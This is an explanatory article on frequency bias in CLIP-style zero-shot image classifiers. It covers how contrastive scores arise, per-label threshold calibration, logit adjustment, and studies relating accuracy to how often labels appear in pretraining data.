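# Frequency bias in CLIP-style zero-shot classifiers and per-label threshold calibration

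## How CLIP scores an image against a label

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Comparing the two embeddings gives a score for how well the image and text match. People use CLIP and the many later models that copy its design to recognise objects without collecting labelled examples. They embed the name of an object and check how high each photograph scores against it.

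This works well only if a given score means roughly the same thing for every name. Several research groups argue that it doesn't, because names that are common in the training data get higher scores than rare ones, a tendency called frequency bias. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write in their paper on *VIRO*, a system that finds the object a sentence describes, that "person" and "car" typically score higher than more specialised objects, and that one fixed threshold is therefore unfair across categories. Testing for this bias or correcting it requires knowing how CLIP computes the score.

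### From captions to a classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Each training step uses a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. CLIP embeds each image and caption as a vector, rescales the vectors to length 1, and takes the dot product of every image vector with every caption vector. Because the vectors have length 1, this is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the $N^2$ similarities, $N$ are for true pairs and the rest are for mismatches.

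Training pushes the true pairs up and the mismatches down. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\alpha\, x_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha\, x_i\cdot t_j}}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss is small when the share for the image's own caption is close to 1. A second, symmetric term does the same for each caption against all the images in the batch.

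CLIP learns the logit scale, $\alpha$, during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and it ends up at about that value. It has to be large because the similarities span a narrow range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which used CLIP to grade image captions, reports no negative similarities and values generally from about 0 to 0.4. Without the scale, a caption at 0.4 would get only about 1.5 times the share of a caption at 0. With a scale of 100, a caption that leads another by 0.01 gets about 2.7 times its share.

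Turning this into a zero-shot classifier, meaning one built from label names alone, takes no further training. The user puts each label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and embeds the resulting text, and that embedding serves as the label's detector. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object categories, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy by using this template instead of the bare name. They gained another 3.5 points by averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates, which still gives one vector per label.

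Radford and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary linear classifier without bias terms. A classifier trained on labelled images usually has a bias for each class, which is a number it adds to that class's score regardless of the image.

### Choosing a label and accepting a label

The first way to use the scores is to choose among labels. Given $K$ candidates, the program takes the one with the highest similarity (the argmax). To get a "probability" as well, it applies the softmax from training to the candidate list:

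$$p(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\, s(x,l)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\alpha\, s(x,k)}}$$

where $s(x,l)$ is the similarity score of image $x$ with label $l$.

The second use is to accept or reject a single label, for example to decide whether a picture contains a spinning wheel. The program compares the label's score with a threshold. Unlike an argmax, this allows several labels to apply to the same picture, or none.

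The softmax probability measures how well a label matches the image relative to the other labels in the list, so thresholding it does not reliably show whether the label is present. If the list is "dog" and "aeroplane", a photograph of a wolf will probably be classified as a dog with near certainty. If "wolf" is added, the probability of "dog" falls sharply, although the image's similarity with "dog" has not changed.

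Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's predictions depended heavily on which labels were in the list. They classified photographs of faces using 14 labels for race and gender, three crime-related labels and four non-human ones. CLIP assigned 35.0% of the images of children aged 3 to 9 to a crime-related or non-human label. Adding the label "child" cut that to 4.3%. In another test, on frames from surveillance cameras, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 51.1% when the list also contained a caption close to the right one, such as one with the wrong car colour. Adding a caption cannot move an image between the existing captions in an argmax, so the entire drop came from images assigned to the added captions. Probability cut-offs also depend on the list. For photographs of members of the US Congress, Radford and colleagues compared cut-offs of 0.5% and 4%, and the lower one returned labels such as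 "nanny" and "mobster". Neither cut-off would carry over to a longer or shorter list.

The alternative is to threshold the raw similarity. LAION-400M, a public set of image-caption pairs, was built by dropping every pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a threshold chosen by human inspection. For its larger successor, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used cut-offs of 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others, which already amounts to separate thresholds for two groups of text. The cut-off also depends on the CLIP model. A third dataset, DataComp, kept the top 30% of its pairs, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) gives the corresponding cut-off as 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a bigger one. Classifiers can also use thresholds. *CLOSP* (2025) used a model for satellite images to test for 12 kinds of content, such as water and trees, and accepted any whose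 score exceeded the mean of all scores.

Some images have higher raw similarities to every text than other images do, so a fixed cut-off accepts labels more readily for those images. A softmax removes this effect, because adding the same amount to all of an image's scores leaves the shares unchanged. Park and colleagues note that the suitable CLIP threshold varies with the image. Their check on a detected object combines a softmax with a threshold. It compares the label with one common category at a time, averages the label's two-way softmax shares, and accepts the label if the average reaches the threshold. This cancels image-wide shifts, but the result depends on which common categories are in the bank.

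*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, whose training loss removes the dependence on the list of candidate labels by treating each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. A sigmoid function turns the score $\alpha\, s(x,l) + b$ into a probability without using any other text. The bias $b$ is a single learned number for all texts, so it works like one global threshold and can't correct for differences between labels. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), people classifying with SigLIP typically apply a softmax over the candidates anyway.

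### Per-label offsets

A per-label offset is an amount by which a label's scores are too high or too low on all images, whatever the cause. The following numbers are invented, though they sit in the range that Hessel and colleagues saw. Suppose "person" scores 0.27 on images that contain a person and 0.22 on images that don't, while "spinning wheel" scores 0.21 when present and 0.14 when absent. CLIP separates present from absent perfectly for both labels. (Real scores scatter around such values, so real error rates would not be all or nothing.)

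| Image shows | "person" score | "spinning wheel" score | Softmax share of "person" | "person" − 0.245 | "spinning wheel" − 0.175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only a person | 0.27 | 0.14 | over 99.99% | +0.025 | −0.035 |
| only a spinning wheel | 0.22 | 0.21 | 73% | −0.025 | +0.035 |
| both | 0.27 | 0.21 | 99.8% | +0.025 | +0.035 |
| neither | 0.22 | 0.14 | 99.97% | −0.025 | −0.035 |

No single cut-off classifies all four scores correctly. A cut-off low enough to accept "spinning wheel" at 0.21 for an image that contains one also accepts "person" at 0.22 for an image with no person. Separate cut-offs of 0.245 for "person" and 0.175 for "spinning wheel", each halfway between that label's two scores, classify all four correctly.

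The argmax is also wrong on the image with only a spinning wheel, where "person" wins by 0.01 and gets a softmax probability of 73%. The last row is in a way worse, because "person" gets a probability close to 100% on an image that contains neither object. This happens partly because of the offset and partly because softmax probabilities must sum to 100% across the listed labels, even when none of them fits.

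"Person" scores 0.06 higher when both objects are present and 0.08 higher when both are absent, so the offset here is about 0.07. At a logit scale of 100, this adds 7 to the exponent, which multiplies the odds in favour of "person" by about 1,100.

A classifier with no bias term can still have per-label offsets. A label's average similarity score over any set of images equals the dot product of its text embedding with the average image embedding. That average embedding is not zero, because the similarities are practically never negative, so a label whose text embedding points more in its direction gets a larger offset on every image.

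A high average score doesn't prove that a label has an offset. People appear in many photographs, so "person" should score high on average in most collections. A cleaner test is to measure a label's score on images where the label is absent, or to compare labels' scores with presence held equal.

Frequency bias is the special case in which a label's offset rises with how often the label occurs in the pretraining data. A label could also score high because its name is vague or because the template suits it.

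### Thresholds, priors and normalised scores

Giving each label its own threshold $\delta_l$ is the same operation as subtracting a number from that label's scores and cutting at zero:

$$s(x,l) \ge \delta_l \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s(x,l) - \delta_l \ge 0$$

After the subtraction, every score in the last two columns of the table is positive where the object is present and negative where it is absent. The subtraction also corrects the argmax for the image that shows only a spinning wheel, where "spinning wheel" now scores higher than "person".

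The same algebra puts several methods with different names into one family. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of the label prior, the share of examples that carry the label, from the scaled score. With $\pi_l$ for the prior, it replaces $\alpha\, s(x,l)$ by $\alpha\, s(x,l) - \log \pi_l$, which is the same as subtracting $\log \pi_l / \alpha$ from the similarity. If "person" were 1,000 times as common as "spinning wheel", the method would lower the score for "person" by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ relative to "spinning wheel", or by 0.069 in similarity with $\alpha = 100$. This is close to the offset in the example, but the example is invented, so the match proves nothing. A frequency ratio of that order does, however, correspond to a few hundredths of cosine similarity. The priors fix only the differences between labels, so accepting or rejecting labels still requires choosing one common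 cut-off.

Score normalisation uses a fixed set of reference images, scored in advance, to estimate the typical score $r_l$ for each label. Some versions subtract $r_l$ from the image's score $s$, and others divide by it. The choice hardly matters for accepting or rejecting a label, because $s/r_l \ge c$ is the same test as $s \ge c\,r_l$, which is again a threshold for each label. It can matter for an argmax. Suppose an image scores 0.295 for "person" and 0.22 for "spinning wheel", and the cut-offs from the table serve as typical scores. Subtraction gives 0.050 for "person" and 0.045 for "spinning wheel", so "person" ranks first. Division gives 1.20 and 1.26, so "spinning wheel" ranks first.

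The methods differ mainly in whether they get the per-label number from labelled images, unlabelled images or a guess about the pretraining data. None of them changes the order of images within a single label: if one photograph outscores another for "spinning wheel" before the correction, it still does afterwards. The methods also don't depend on why the offset exists, so if per-label thresholds improve a classifier, that is evidence of offsets but only weak evidence that frequency caused them.

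### Confidence calibration is a different property

Park and colleagues use "calibration" to mean setting per-label thresholds, but most of the machine-learning literature uses the word differently. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

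The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Temperature scaling, the standard remedy, divides all the scaled scores by one number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ fitted on held-out labelled data. Guo and colleagues found that it cut one network's calibration error on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) later applied it to CLIP models, where it amounts to replacing the logit scale of 100 with $100/T$.

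Dividing every score by the same positive temperature $T$ can't change their order, so the winning label stays the same. In the invented example, "person" gets a 73% share for the image with only a spinning wheel. That share falls to 62% at $T = 2$ and 52% at $T = 10$, but it stays above one half at every temperature, so the classifier never chooses "spinning wheel" for this image.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still have a large offset. Suppose it labels 100 images "person" with 73% confidence each, and 73 of them show a person. Its calibration error on those images is zero, even if the other 27 all show spinning wheels.

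Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and additive bias. The additive bias is a per-label offset correction. Vector scaling brought no general gain over a single temperature, and they report that the two methods reached essentially the same solution. But their networks had been trained on labelled images of the test classes, so they could already have fit those biases. Because a zero-shot classifier has not had that training, their result is a poor guide to how much a per-label correction might help CLIP.

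## What contrastive training should teach a model about label frequency

An ordinary classifier trained on unbalanced data learns to favour common classes, because guessing a common class is right more often. CLIP's training task is different, and a model that solved it perfectly would not favour common labels. If anything, its scores would lean towards rare ones. So if CLIP does favour common labels, that bias has to come from the ways real training falls short of this ideal.

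### The score that minimises the loss

Let $p(x,t)$ be the probability of drawing image $x$ together with caption $t$ from the pretraining data, let $p(x)$ and $p(t)$ be the marginal probabilities, and let $g(x,t) = \alpha\, s(x,t)$ be the scaled score. Each half of CLIP's loss trains the model to match an input with its partner. In the image-to-text half, the model must pick which of $N$ captions came with a given image. The other captions came with other images, so they are in effect random draws from $p(t)$.

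Suppose caption $j$ is the true partner. The probability of getting this particular set of captions is then $p(t_j \mid x)$ times the product of $p(t_k)$ over all the others. Before looking at the captions, every position is equally likely to hold the true partner. Bayes' rule therefore gives, after dividing top and bottom by the product of all $N$ caption probabilities,

$$P(j \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_N) = \frac{p(t_j\mid x)/p(t_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(t_k\mid x)/p(t_k)}$$

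The loss is smallest when the softmax shares equal these probabilities, which happens when $e^{g(x,t)}$ is proportional to $p(t\mid x)/p(t)$. The factor of proportionality can differ from image to image, because it cancels inside the softmax. Since $p(t\mid x)/p(t) = p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))$, taking logarithms gives

$$g(x,t) = \log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} + a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ can be any function of the image. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. It is positive when they occur together more often than chance would produce, and zero when they are unrelated.

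Dividing by $p(t)$ removes the effect of caption frequency. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that it reveals nothing about its caption. If its batch contains one caption about a dog and one about an axolotl, the photograph is equally likely to belong to either, even though dog captions are far more common on the web. The model should therefore score the two captions equally, and it would do worse on average if it favoured the dog caption.

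In the text-to-image half, the model gets one caption and $N$ images. The same argument gives the same logarithm plus $b(t)$, which this half alone allows to be any function of the text. For example, raising the score of "person" by 2 on every image changes nothing when the model is choosing among images for the caption "person". If $b(t) = \log p(t)$, the score becomes $\log p(t \mid x)$, which still depends on the frequency of the text. *Clustering by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2021) points this out for a one-way loss of this kind.

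The image-to-text half removes that freedom, because there "person" competes with other captions for the same image, and an undeserved 2 points would cost accuracy. A score that minimises both halves must satisfy $a(x) = b(t)$ for every image and every text. One side depends only on the image and the other only on the text, so both must equal a single constant $C$:

$$g^*(x,t) = \log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} + C$$

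Zhang, Wada and colleagues (2023) proved in *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* that this score is optimal for the two-way loss, known as symmetric InfoNCE. They also note that the one-way loss leaves an arbitrary function undetermined, a fact that *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses in its proofs. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) extended the two-way result to CLIP in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

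The guessing-game derivation comes from *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* by Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), who also tested it on artificial data. They drew one of 8 or 16 labels, drew a point from that label's cloud of points as the "image", and trained small networks with CLIP's loss. The learned ratios matched the true ones almost exactly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in every setting. This is a mild test because, with at most 16 labels, none is likely to be as rare as labels can be in web captions.

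### Rare labels should reach higher scores

A zero-shot classifier scores prompts such as "a photo of a dog", and the result above is about the prompt's exact wording. To apply it to the label "dog", suppose that captions about dogs use this wording equally often whatever the photograph looks like. The wording then cancels from the ratio $p(t\mid x)/p(t)$, which leaves

$$\alpha\, s(x,l) = \log\frac{p(l\mid x)}{p(l)} + C$$

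where $p(l)$ is the label prior in the pretraining data and $p(l\mid x)$ is the probability that the caption of image $x$ carries the label. Uesaka and colleagues argue that prompt templates come close to meeting this condition, because they contain little about the image beyond the label. The constant $C$ is the same for all labels, so the numbers below leave it out.

When an image certainly matches label $l$, $p(l\mid x) = 1$ and the score reaches its maximum of $-\log p(l)$. That is 2.3 for a label with a share of 0.1 and 6.9 for a label with a share of 0.001. The rare label scores 4.6 higher on its matching images than the common label does on its own, a difference of 0.046 in cosine similarity at a logit scale of 100.

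In a batch of 32,768 pairs, about 3,277 captions carry the common label. Given a matching image, even a perfect model can only divide its probability evenly among those captions, giving each one 10 times its chance probability. Only about 33 captions carry the rare label, so each gets 1,000 times its chance probability. The natural logarithms of 10 and 1,000 are 2.3 and 6.9.

### An ideal model would still need per-label thresholds

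A natural rule is to accept a label when it is more likely present than not, so when $p(l\mid x) > 0.5$. For the ideal score this means

$$\alpha\, s(x,l) > \log\frac{0.5}{p(l)}$$

The cut-off is 1.6 for the label with a share of 0.1 and 6.2 for the label with a share of 0.001. The table also shows the results of using one label's cut-off for both.

| Label prior | Highest possible score | Cut-off for "more likely than not" | Probability needed to pass 1.6 | Probability needed to pass 6.2 |
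|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 50% | impossible |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 0.5% | 50% |

With a shared cut-off of 1.6, the program would accept the rare label on images that have a 0.5% chance of showing it. With a shared cut-off of 6.2, it would never accept the common label. The right cut-offs again differ by 0.046 in cosine similarity, which is large when most similarities lie between 0 and 0.4.

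Here, the rare label needs the higher threshold. Under the frequency-bias account, common labels such as "person" score too high, so their thresholds should go up and those of rare labels should go down. Checking whether the best thresholds rise or fall with label frequency would therefore help distinguish the two accounts.

These cut-offs assume that the user's images have the same mix of labels as the pretraining data. Suppose instead that a label has share $\pi$ in the user's images, while images with the label, and images without it, look the same as before. With $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$, Bayes' rule moves the cut-off to

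$$\log\frac{r}{1 + p(l)\,(r-1)}$$

If both labels appear in 10% of the user's images, the cut-offs are 1.6 and 2.2, and the gap shrinks to 0.006 in cosine similarity. So an ideal model's thresholds depend mostly on how common each label is in the user's images. Under frequency bias, the thresholds would also depend on how common each label was in the pretraining data, even if the labels were equally common in the user's images.

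### Two readings of the softmax output

Logit adjustment instead assumes that CLIP's softmax output is $p(l\mid x)$ under the pretraining prior. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses this assumption to justify subtracting the log prior. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) also treats the softmax output as a posterior, which it then refines.

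For the ideal score, the softmax output is something else. It is proportional to $p(l\mid x)/p(l)$, which is the posterior for a world where all the candidate labels are equally common. The two readings differ by $\log p(l)$ for each label, so they cannot both hold exactly unless every label has the same prior. They lead to different corrections for a classifier that picks one label per image:

| Labels in the user's images | If the softmax output is the pretraining posterior | If the score is the ideal one |
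|---|---|---|
| All equally common | subtract $\log p(l)$ | change nothing |
| As common as in pretraining | change nothing | add $\log p(l)$ |

Uesaka and colleagues prove that the classifier in the bottom-right entry is close to optimal when the score is ideal and the prompts are good proxies for the labels.

On a balanced test set, if the score is ideal, subtracting the log prior wrongly multiplies the odds of a label with share 0.001 against one with share 0.1 by 100. If the posterior reading is right, leaving the scores alone wrongly favours the common label by the same factor. A real model could also fall in between, with part of the log prior left in its scores. The two-way loss rules out the posterior reading at its optimum, which is a theoretical argument against that reading, but nobody trains CLIP to that optimum.

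### SigLIP's loss and its one bias term

SigLIP replaces the guessing game with a yes-or-no question about each pair. For image $i$ and text $j$ in a batch, Zhai and colleagues set $z_{ij} = 1$ if the two belong together and $-1$ if they don't, and the pair adds

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-z_{ij}\,(\alpha\, s(x_i,t_j) + b)}\right)$$

to the loss. Almost all pairs are mismatches. A batch of about 16,000 contains 268 million of them, against 16,000 matches. Without the bias $b$, the model would spend its first steps pushing all scores down to reflect this. Zhai and colleagues therefore started $b$ at $-10$, which is close to the logarithm of the true odds of a match in such a batch, about $-9.7$. In their tests this raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 62.0% to 63.0%, while starting $b$ at 0 gave 61.7%.

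Uchiyama and colleagues worked out what this loss teaches. With $\nu$ mismatched texts for every matching one, the minimum is at

$$\alpha\, s(x,t) + b = \log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} - \log \nu$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) likewise derives pointwise mutual information as the optimum of both the sigmoid-type and the softmax loss. So SigLIP's ideal score, like CLIP's, is free of the label prior and reaches higher values for rare labels.

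The bias absorbs $\log\nu$, which depends on the make-up of the batch and is the same for every text, so $\log\nu$ does not change the per-label offsets.

SigLIP's output also isn't the probability that the label is present. With $\nu = 16{,}383$ negatives per positive, an ideal SigLIP would give a certain match a probability of 0.06% if the label's share is 0.1 and 5.8% if it is 0.001, so a 50% cut-off would reject both.

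Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that the sigmoid loss can fall to zero exactly when a single cut-off separates all matching pairs from all mismatched ones. For the one-way softmax loss to fall to zero, each image or each text, depending on the direction, can have its own cut-off. They find that one cut-off nearly works for a SigLIP model on ImageNet.

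But zero loss is possible only if each image has one right caption that fits no other image in the data. If two images share the caption "a photo of a dog", the same image and text count as a match in one place and a mismatch in another, so the loss can't reach zero and the probability argument applies again. The ImageNet finding also fits the ideal score fairly well, because that benchmark's labels are equally common, which brings the ideal cut-offs close together.

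In Uchiyama and colleagues' artificial data, SigLIP's loss recovered the true ratios much less reliably than CLIP's. Its $R^2$ ranged from 0.09 to 0.99.

### Where real training can fall short

The derivation assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities, but it sees few examples of rare labels. A label that appears in one caption in a million has about 400 examples among CLIP's 400 million pairs. The model must also learn a higher score for that label, since its ideal score on matching images is 13.8 above chance, compared with 2.3 for a label that appears in one caption in ten. If training stops before the model reaches either ideal score, the rare label should fall further short.

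The evidence that CLIP is less accurate on rare labels is stronger than the evidence that it gives them lower scores. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, compared accuracy on each ImageNet class with the class's frequency in the pretraining data. CLIP's accuracy depended on frequency, though less than that of supervised classifiers. However, the number of images that CLIP assigned to each class was uncorrelated with frequency. If common labels had large offsets, CLIP should have predicted them too often. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation partly to the small set of classes in each batch, an explanation they tested by training on random subsets of classes.

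**Limited capacity.** A table of dot products between $d$-dimensional vectors, plus a constant, has rank at most $d+1$, so it can't match every possible table of ideal scores for more than $d+1$ pairs. Uesaka and colleagues prove that some error is then unavoidable, and the review *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) lists this among the main results on what CLIP can learn. SigLIP 2 has about 1,000 dimensions for about 10 billion examples, according to Bangachev and colleagues.

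The proof doesn't show how the error is distributed across labels. Common labels contribute more terms to the loss, so a network with too little capacity would plausibly fit the rare ones less well, but this is conjecture. Some evidence also suggests that the limit matters little in practice. Uesaka and colleagues built a richer similarity without this limit and trained it on about 3 million pairs. Its average zero-shot accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 27.04%, against 27.25% for a version of the same model restricted to plain dot products.

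*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) raises the related objection that a bounded similarity can't match pointwise mutual information, which falls to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together. This seems a minor problem for CLIP, because similarities from 0 to 0.4 at a logit scale of 100 give logits from 0 to 40, enough for ratios of $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$.

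An ambiguous label name gets lower scores even from an ideal model. If half of all captions with the word "crane" are about birds and half are about machines, a photograph of the bird scores $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ lower for "crane" than it would for an equally well-learned word that meant only the bird.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, report that CLIP disfavours some class names, such as an aircraft variant named without its manufacturer. This offset may have nothing to do with frequency, but the example can't establish that, because such a variant is probably rare in captions too. They also note that a bad name and a real shortage of that class in the user's images both act as one offset per class, and the text alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A label can also be a hub, a text that is the nearest match for far more images than it should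 be, without being especially common.

Captions often omit obvious labels, such as "person" for a photograph of a person. If captions mention the person in one out of five such photographs, regardless of what else is in them, then $p(l\mid x)$ and $p(l)$ are both a fifth of what they would be if every caption mentioned the person, and the ratio $p(l\mid x)/p(l)$ stays the same.

Omitting a label from captions changes its score only when the omission is uneven across images. If captions mention people in the background a tenth as often as people in general, the score for "person" drops by 2.3 on images with people in the background. This makes those people harder to detect, but it lowers a common label's scores, so it doesn't produce the frequency bias that Park and colleagues describe. The size of the effect in web captions is conjecture.

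Captions can also teach a model to associate a label with the background. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) traces this to objects and scenes that occur together in the training pairs, and it shows that a label can get a score from the background alone. Because people appear in so many kinds of scene, "person" might score slightly higher on most images, which would look like a frequency effect. Experiments support the background effect, but its link to frequency is a guess.

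When several images in a batch have the same caption, the loss treats each image's caption as a wrong answer for the others. Zhai and colleagues concede that the assumption behind this is "usually noisy and imperfect". Repeats can be frequent. When Wen and colleagues generated captions from class names, a batch of 1,024 contained only about 600 distinct classes.

The derivation already includes these false negatives, so they are not a separate source of error. A common caption appears as a negative in proportion to its frequency, which subtracts $\log p(t)$ from its score. Repeated captions therefore lower the scores of common labels, whereas frequency bias would require something that raises them.

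## Measurements of the frequency effect

Since 2024, several groups have measured how much less accurately CLIP models recognise rare labels than common ones. Per-label thresholds correct a different error, in which common labels score too high on images that don't show them. There is much less evidence for this second error.

### Accuracy, prediction counts and absent scores

Papers on frequency bias use three different measurements and often treat them as one. A label's accuracy is the share of its images that the classifier gets right. Its prediction count is the number of images the classifier assigns to it, correctly or not. Its absent score is its average similarity score on images that don't show it.

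On a test set with $n$ images per class, accuracy and prediction count are linked by

$$\text{prediction count} = n \times \text{accuracy} + \text{false positives}$$

so two classifiers with the same accuracies can have very different prediction counts. In the invented example below, there are 100 images of each class, and the classifier misses 40 of each kind of spider.

| Class | Accuracy | Prediction count if it confuses the spiders with each other | Prediction count if it calls the missed spiders "person" |
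|---|---|---|---|
| person | 96% | 96 | 176 |
| barn spider | 60% | 102 | 62 |
| garden spider | 60% | 102 | 62 |

Lowering the score of "person" could recover many of the missed spiders in the last column. It would not help the classifier that confuses the two spiders, and raising the score of one spider would only move images over from the other. So low accuracy on rare labels doesn't imply that the scores have a per-label offset.

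Prediction counts are better evidence of an offset, but they don't directly measure a label's scores on images where it is absent. Each image is assigned the label with the highest score, so a label's count also depends on the other labels' scores. Suppose "person" scores 0.22 on every image without a person, and the correct label always scores 0.27. "Person" would never be predicted wrongly, so its count would look correct. But a program that accepts every label above 0.20 would find a person in every image.

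### How researchers count labels

Web captions have no class labels, so a label's frequency in pretraining data can only be estimated. The simplest approach is to search the captions for the label's name. Wen and colleagues searched for each ImageNet class name and its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. They ignored word order to catch more matches, and for some ambiguous names they excluded captions containing words that suggested another meaning, such as "truck" for the animal class "ram".

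Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, used language models to count the pretraining captions that refer to each class. They asked ChatGPT for common names for each class, so that a caption about "running shoes" also counts for "sneaker". Because a search for "tiger" also returns tiger sharks and Tiger Woods, they had Llama-2 judge whether each caption referred to the class as defined. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the accepted captions were correct on a small validation set. The accuracy of the counts over the whole pretraining set is unknown because nobody has labelled it.

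In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked images as well as captions. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and searched the pretraining captions for each one. They also ran RAM++, which tags the objects in an image, over the pretraining images. They counted an image-caption pair for a concept only if both the image and the caption matched it.

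If captions are matched to labels without regard to word order, a caption about a snake on the road at night counts toward "night snake". A few hundred such matches hardly change the count for "dog", but they could make up most of the count for a rare species. Also requiring an image tagger to find the concept in the image removes many of these false matches but adds the tagger's own errors, which are probably worse for rare concepts.

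Captions and images also often disagree. Udandarao and colleagues found that the share of pairs whose caption and image had no concept in common ranged from 5% in LAION-400M to 36% in YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs. The right way to count a label's frequency therefore depends on the question, because the ideal contrastive score depends on how many captions carry the label, whereas a model learns what the label looks like from pairs whose caption and image match.

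Still, the estimates mostly agree. Wen and colleagues compared their simple counts with those of Parashar and colleagues and found high correlations on every set of classes they tried except DTD, a set of textures with names such as "smeared" and "stained". Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four public pretraining sets correlated at 0.63 to 0.97. This matters because researchers have to use public sets as stand-ins for CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not released.

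### Accuracy rises with frequency, with a lot of scatter

Parashar and colleagues tested OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP, trained on LAION-400M and on its larger successor LAION-2B. For each test dataset they called the rarest 20% of classes the tail and the rest the head. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the model size on which they focused (ViT-B/32):

| Test dataset | LAION-400M: head | LAION-400M: tail | LAION-2B: head | LAION-2B: tail |
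|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.8 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 69.1 | 40.1 | 73.0 | 49.0 |
| Flowers | 70.0 | 50.6 | 75.6 | 50.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 65.0 | 23.9 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Pets | 87.4 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| Food | 80.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 54.3 | 55.2 | 58.0 | 55.2 |
| Average of nine datasets | 65.7 | 52.5 | 68.6 | 58.4 |

The gap on ImageNet is about 10 points with the smaller training set and 7 with the larger one. It is much wider for birds and flowers, and it disappears or reverses for food. EuroSAT has only 10 classes, so its tail contains two. Satellite images are so rare in LAION-400M that the search found at most one image for some EuroSAT classes.

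Rare ImageNet classes may also be harder to classify, so the gap on ImageNet may not be due to frequency alone. According to Wen and colleagues, the common classes include "T-shirt" and "mobile phone", while the rare ones are mostly narrow biological classes such as "barn spider" and "gyromitra" (a fungus). These would be hard to tell from similar classes however many captions mentioned them. The bird and flower results are better evidence of a frequency effect, because the classes in each set are about equally narrow and the gaps are still large.

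Parashar and colleagues also tested the effect by replacing each class name in the prompt with its most frequent synonym in the pretraining captions, for example "cash machine" with "ATM". This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 62.9% to 63.6%, and the average over nine datasets from 62.7% to 65.8%. The images and the model stayed the same, so the gain came from the wording, though a common name may help partly because it is clearer.

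They then trained a linear classifier on 500 pretraining images per class and added it to the zero-shot classifier. Accuracy rose, but the gap between head and tail classes on ImageNet only fell from 9.6 to 8.9 points with the LAION-400M model. The average gap over the nine datasets grew from 13.2 to 16.5 points. If the gap were mostly a per-label offset, training on balanced data should have shrunk it more, although the zero-shot classifier would have kept some of any offset.

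Udandarao and colleagues tested 10 CLIP models on 17 classification and 2 retrieval datasets. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of concept frequency, so each tenfold increase in a concept's examples added about the same number of percentage points. The trend held when they removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a training set of 200 million. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, which is some evidence against the idea that rare concepts are merely harder.

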